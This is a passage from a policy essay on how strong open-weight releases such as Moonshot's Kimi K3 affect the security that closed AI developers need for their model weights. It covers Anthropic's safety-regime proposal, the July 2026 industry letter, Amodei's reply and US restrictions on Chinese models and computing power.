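Praising a rival's release is easy, but it may be a less likely tactic than that suggests. To use the EU exemption, a developer has to maintain that its own product is inferior to one customers can get for free, and a regulator could compare that claim with the company's advertising. A strong open-weight model also takes customers from closed ones, and the lost sales may be much larger than the saving on security.

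The incentive follows from the wording of the rules, but no event in 2026 clearly shows a company acting on it. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. If they had mainly wanted lower security costs, they would have had reason to welcome strong Chinese releases. OpenAI later signed the July letter, but the signatories did not ask for lighter security duties. Nvidia and Microsoft, which also signed, had plainer commercial reasons to support open-weight models, because they sell chips and cloud services to people who run them.

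A rule that ignores a developer's own releases would reduce the incentive to seek looser security requirements through open releases. But a closed developer would still benefit from other companies' releases, and the rule could remove that benefit only by ignoring models that attackers have.

### Developers inside and outside a common safety regime

Anthropic offers a different reason for lowering security, based on who might steal the weights. In version 3.4 of its policy, it recommends that models that can largely automate AI research have enough security to stop the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

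The reasoning is presumably that a member who stole a model would still have to meet the regime's safety requirements when using it, so theft between members would cause commercial harm but would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The rule works only if the regime can check what its members do with any model they hold, including one they deny having.

If an open-weight developer with the support of a powerful state stays outside, the required security hardly falls no matter how many other companies join, because Anthropic sets the level by the strongest outsider. Any open-weight developer that stays outside is also more dangerous than its own intentions suggest, because if it steals a model and publishes the weights, every criminal group can get them too.

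The outsider may instead publish its own model that matches the closed ones. Anthropic's recommendation includes no instructions for this case. The table combines who might steal a model with what they can already download.

| | No equal open-weight model | Equal open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **All leading developers and their governments are in the regime** | Guard against criminals and states outside it | Little reason to guard this model against theft |
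| **An open-weight developer is outside** | Guard against that developer and its backers as well | Little reason to guard this model, but strong reason to guard better ones |

An outsider can therefore do more to reduce the security a particular model needs by releasing an equally capable open-weight model than by joining the regime. This is bad for the regime's members, who accept restrictions to keep a capability from dangerous actors, because a company that accepted none can make their effort pointless.

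Amodei acknowledges a similar problem with the mandatory safety tests he supports. He says that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. An agreement limited to biology wouldn't obviously count as the regime that Anthropic has in mind for models that automate AI research. Under such an agreement, a developer could trust Chinese companies not to misuse a stolen model for biological weapons but still have to protect the model from them for other reasons.

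### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 turned these questions into a political dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model performed nearly as well as leading American models at a fraction of the cost. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which Moonshot denied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to TechRadar.

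The July 24 letter responded to the threat of restrictions. The signatories urged Washington to avoid premature limits on open-weight models and to give startups and researchers more computing power. They conceded that a developer can't control weights after releasing them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

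The letter does not propose any protections for closed weights. Its most relevant point is that closed models can be breached, which the signatories use as an argument for openness. That risk is at least as good an argument for better security, because a thief who keeps a stolen model private gives defenders none of the access the signatories value.

In his reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case. He called for stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models,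 open or closed.

The main text of the essay doesn't address the security of closed weights either, but Amodei's two concerns have different implications for it. If the main danger is that a rival state takes the lead, developers should protect their best models most strongly and have less reason to protect models no more capable than those the state can already download. If the danger is an attack by a small group, an equally dangerous public model removes most of the benefit of guarding the closed one. His proposed tests could also show whether two models are equally dangerous.

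Kimi K3 alarmed Washington because its overall performance came close to that of the leading models. This wouldn't justify relaxing security for the leading models, because Kimi K3 was far behind them in the government tests of cyberattack capability.

### What the US government decided

The Trump administration considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The Decoder reports that it backed off after objections from Silicon Valley. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Chinese experts in the state-run Global Times who said such restrictions would not halt China's progress.

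The government did restrict its own use of DeepSeek products. On July 24, the same day as the letter, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying them and remove those they had, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. The department cited risks such as the storage of user data in China, and did not publish the order until October. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

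On November 20, two House committee chairmen recommended banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The administration has discussed a milder plan to make American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use. CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from November, adds that officials had so far stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies.

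These measures would change who uses Chinese models legally in the United States, but they wouldn't take the weights away from attackers. Amodei makes the same point about bans, arguing that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A developer therefore couldn't cite a ban on Kimi K3 as evidence that attackers no longer have it, and the ban wouldn't be a good reason for a regulator to tighten the security of equivalent closed models.

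The Commerce Department's new rule on computing power could make a real difference, because it affects which models Chinese developers can build next. It took effect on November 19 and covers certain overseas data centres that give companies based in China remote access to large amounts of advanced computing power. Guidance issued on December 1 requires some existing operators to obtain permission by February 17, 2027 if they want to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. A source told Reuters that the rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which had been due in November, until early 2027 or later. (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai.)

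Those estimates come from unnamed sources, and the rule's effect will depend partly on how quickly Chinese developers can switch to Huawei chips. If the rule slows them down, closed models will keep their lead over open-weight ones for longer, and developers will have fewer occasions to relax security. The rule could also make theft more attractive, because a company that can't get enough chips to train a leading model may still have enough to run a stolen one.
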